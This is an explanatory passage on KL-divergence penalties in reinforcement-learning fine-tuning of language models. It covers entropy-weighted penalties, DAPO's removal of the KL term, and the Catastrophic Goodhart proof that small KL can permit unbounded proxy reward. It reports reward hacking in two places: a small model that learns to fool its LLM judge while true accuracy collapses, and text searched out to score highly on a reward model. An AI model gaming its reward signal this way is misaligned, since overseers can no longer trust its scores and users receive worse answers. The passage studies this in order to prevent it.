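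A uniform penalty pulls the policy back towards the old habit exactly where it needs to change. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiply each token's log-ratio by $J^b$, where $J$ is the reference's certainty:

$$J = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference's next-token distribution and $H_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. With the exponent $b = 150$ from their main run, a token with $J = 0.999$ keeps 86% of its penalty, one with $J = 0.99$ keeps 22%, and one with $J = 0.9$ keeps almost none of it.

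They tested this on a model that had learned up to seven digits and solved 48.8% of sums of two eight-digit numbers. Under the weighted penalty it learned eight-digit addition faster, and its probability of the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the ordinary penalty that probability often fell back to its starting level. They describe the improvement as significant, but their nine-seed sweep of $b$ found only a slight gain for values from 10 to 500, with wide error margins. At $b = 10{,}000$ performance dropped sharply. That exponent removes the penalty from all but the most certain tokens, so the drop suggests that this model needed some restraint.

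The method relies on the reference being unsure where it is wrong. If the reference is confidently wrong, the full penalty still applies at its mistakes, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. In open-ended writing, uncertain tokens are often the ones where many continuations are good. Loosening the penalty there would stop it from protecting variety, so the addition result probably doesn't transfer to tasks with many acceptable answers.

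### Training with no penalty

DAPO drops the KL term. The paper argues that preference training aims to align a model without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model that learns long chains of reasoning can diverge greatly from its initial distribution, so the restriction "is not necessary". With a checker providing the reward, DAPO trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B to 50% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for plain GRPO.

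The paper attributes the 20-point gain to five other changes, made one at a time: masking over-long answers (+6), raising the upper clip bound (+2), a graded length penalty (+3), weighting tokens equally (+1) and filtering out prompts with all-right or all-wrong groups (+8). Its table doesn't compare the same run with and without a KL term, so the gain is not evidence for removing the penalty. Others have removed it anyway. *UloRL* (2025), a method for very long outputs, adopts the removal directly from DAPO, and Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models trained on rule-based rewards without the penalty.

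The NVIDIA team object that the argument applies to base models, which have to change a great deal to reason at length. Their own starting model could already do so, and they found that a small penalty helped keep training stable and entropy up. This is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but it doesn't cover every case. Zhang and Ba started their search runs from a base model and still needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when training all the weights.

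Without a KL term, clipping still limits how fast the policy can change. DAPO's upper bound stops the reward from raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than when the token was sampled. A token that reached this bound in every round would take about 56 rounds to go from a probability of one in a million to near certainty.

With a learned reward, nothing discourages reward hacking once the penalty is dropped. Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising the squared size of the policy gradient instead, which steers training towards flat maxima without tying the policy to a reference. In one test, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school maths, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model judging its answers. The ordinary run learned to fool the judge and its true accuracy collapsed, while the run with gradient regularisation kept improving. They report that the method beat a KL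 penalty across their experiments, which used small models.

### Why a small KL may not be enough

All of these methods assume that a policy close to its reference can't do much harm. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this assumption can fail for the reverse KL. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the reference. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that the reference produces a response with reward above $t$. The reward distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$, as a power law does.

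The proof constructs a bad policy. Choose a constant $c$ and a high threshold $t$. Scale up the probabilities of all responses with reward above $t$ until they total $c/t$, and scale down the rest evenly. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a fraction $c/t$ of responses now earns more than $t$. The reverse KL is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, $-\log \bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the reverse KL goes to zero as $t$ rises. For an exponential tail $e^{-t}$, it approaches $c$, so the gain requires a fixed amount of KL. If $V$ is light-tailed, a reverse KL near zero also keeps the average of $V$ near the reference's. In the heavy-tailed case, the proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the responses get no better.

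Kwa and colleagues treat only the reverse KL, but the same construction gives an upper bound on the forward KL from the reference to this policy. The bound is $-\log(1 - c/t)$, or about $c/t$, so the forward KL goes to zero as $t$ grows, whatever the shape of the tail. The table uses $c = 10$, which raises the average proxy reward by about 15 for the heavy tail and 10 for the light one.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above $t$ | Reverse KL, heavy tail $t^{-3}$ | Reverse KL, light tail $e^{-t}$ | Forward KL, either tail |
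| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 9.99 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 | 0.00001 |

The failure is therefore worse under a forward KL penalty. A light tail protects against it under a reverse penalty, but under a forward penalty any unbounded reward is enough to cause it.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by scoring random text and ordinary chat responses with two open reward models, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for text that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. The best result scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but the chat model's log-probability for it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this text 1% of the time would gain 0.02 in reward, with a reverse KL of 13 nats and a forward KL of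 0.01 nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reverse penalty would be 1.3, which far exceeds the gain, but the forward penalty would be only 0.001.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist close to the reference, but training may not find them. It also doesn't explain most observed reward hacking, which happens with reward models that appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in these cases the error and the true value are not independent, and the responses with the largest errors tend to be worse.

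A reward with fixed limits prevents the runaway gain. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average reward to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ for either direction of the KL, or 0.1 at 0.02 nats. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a reward can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.
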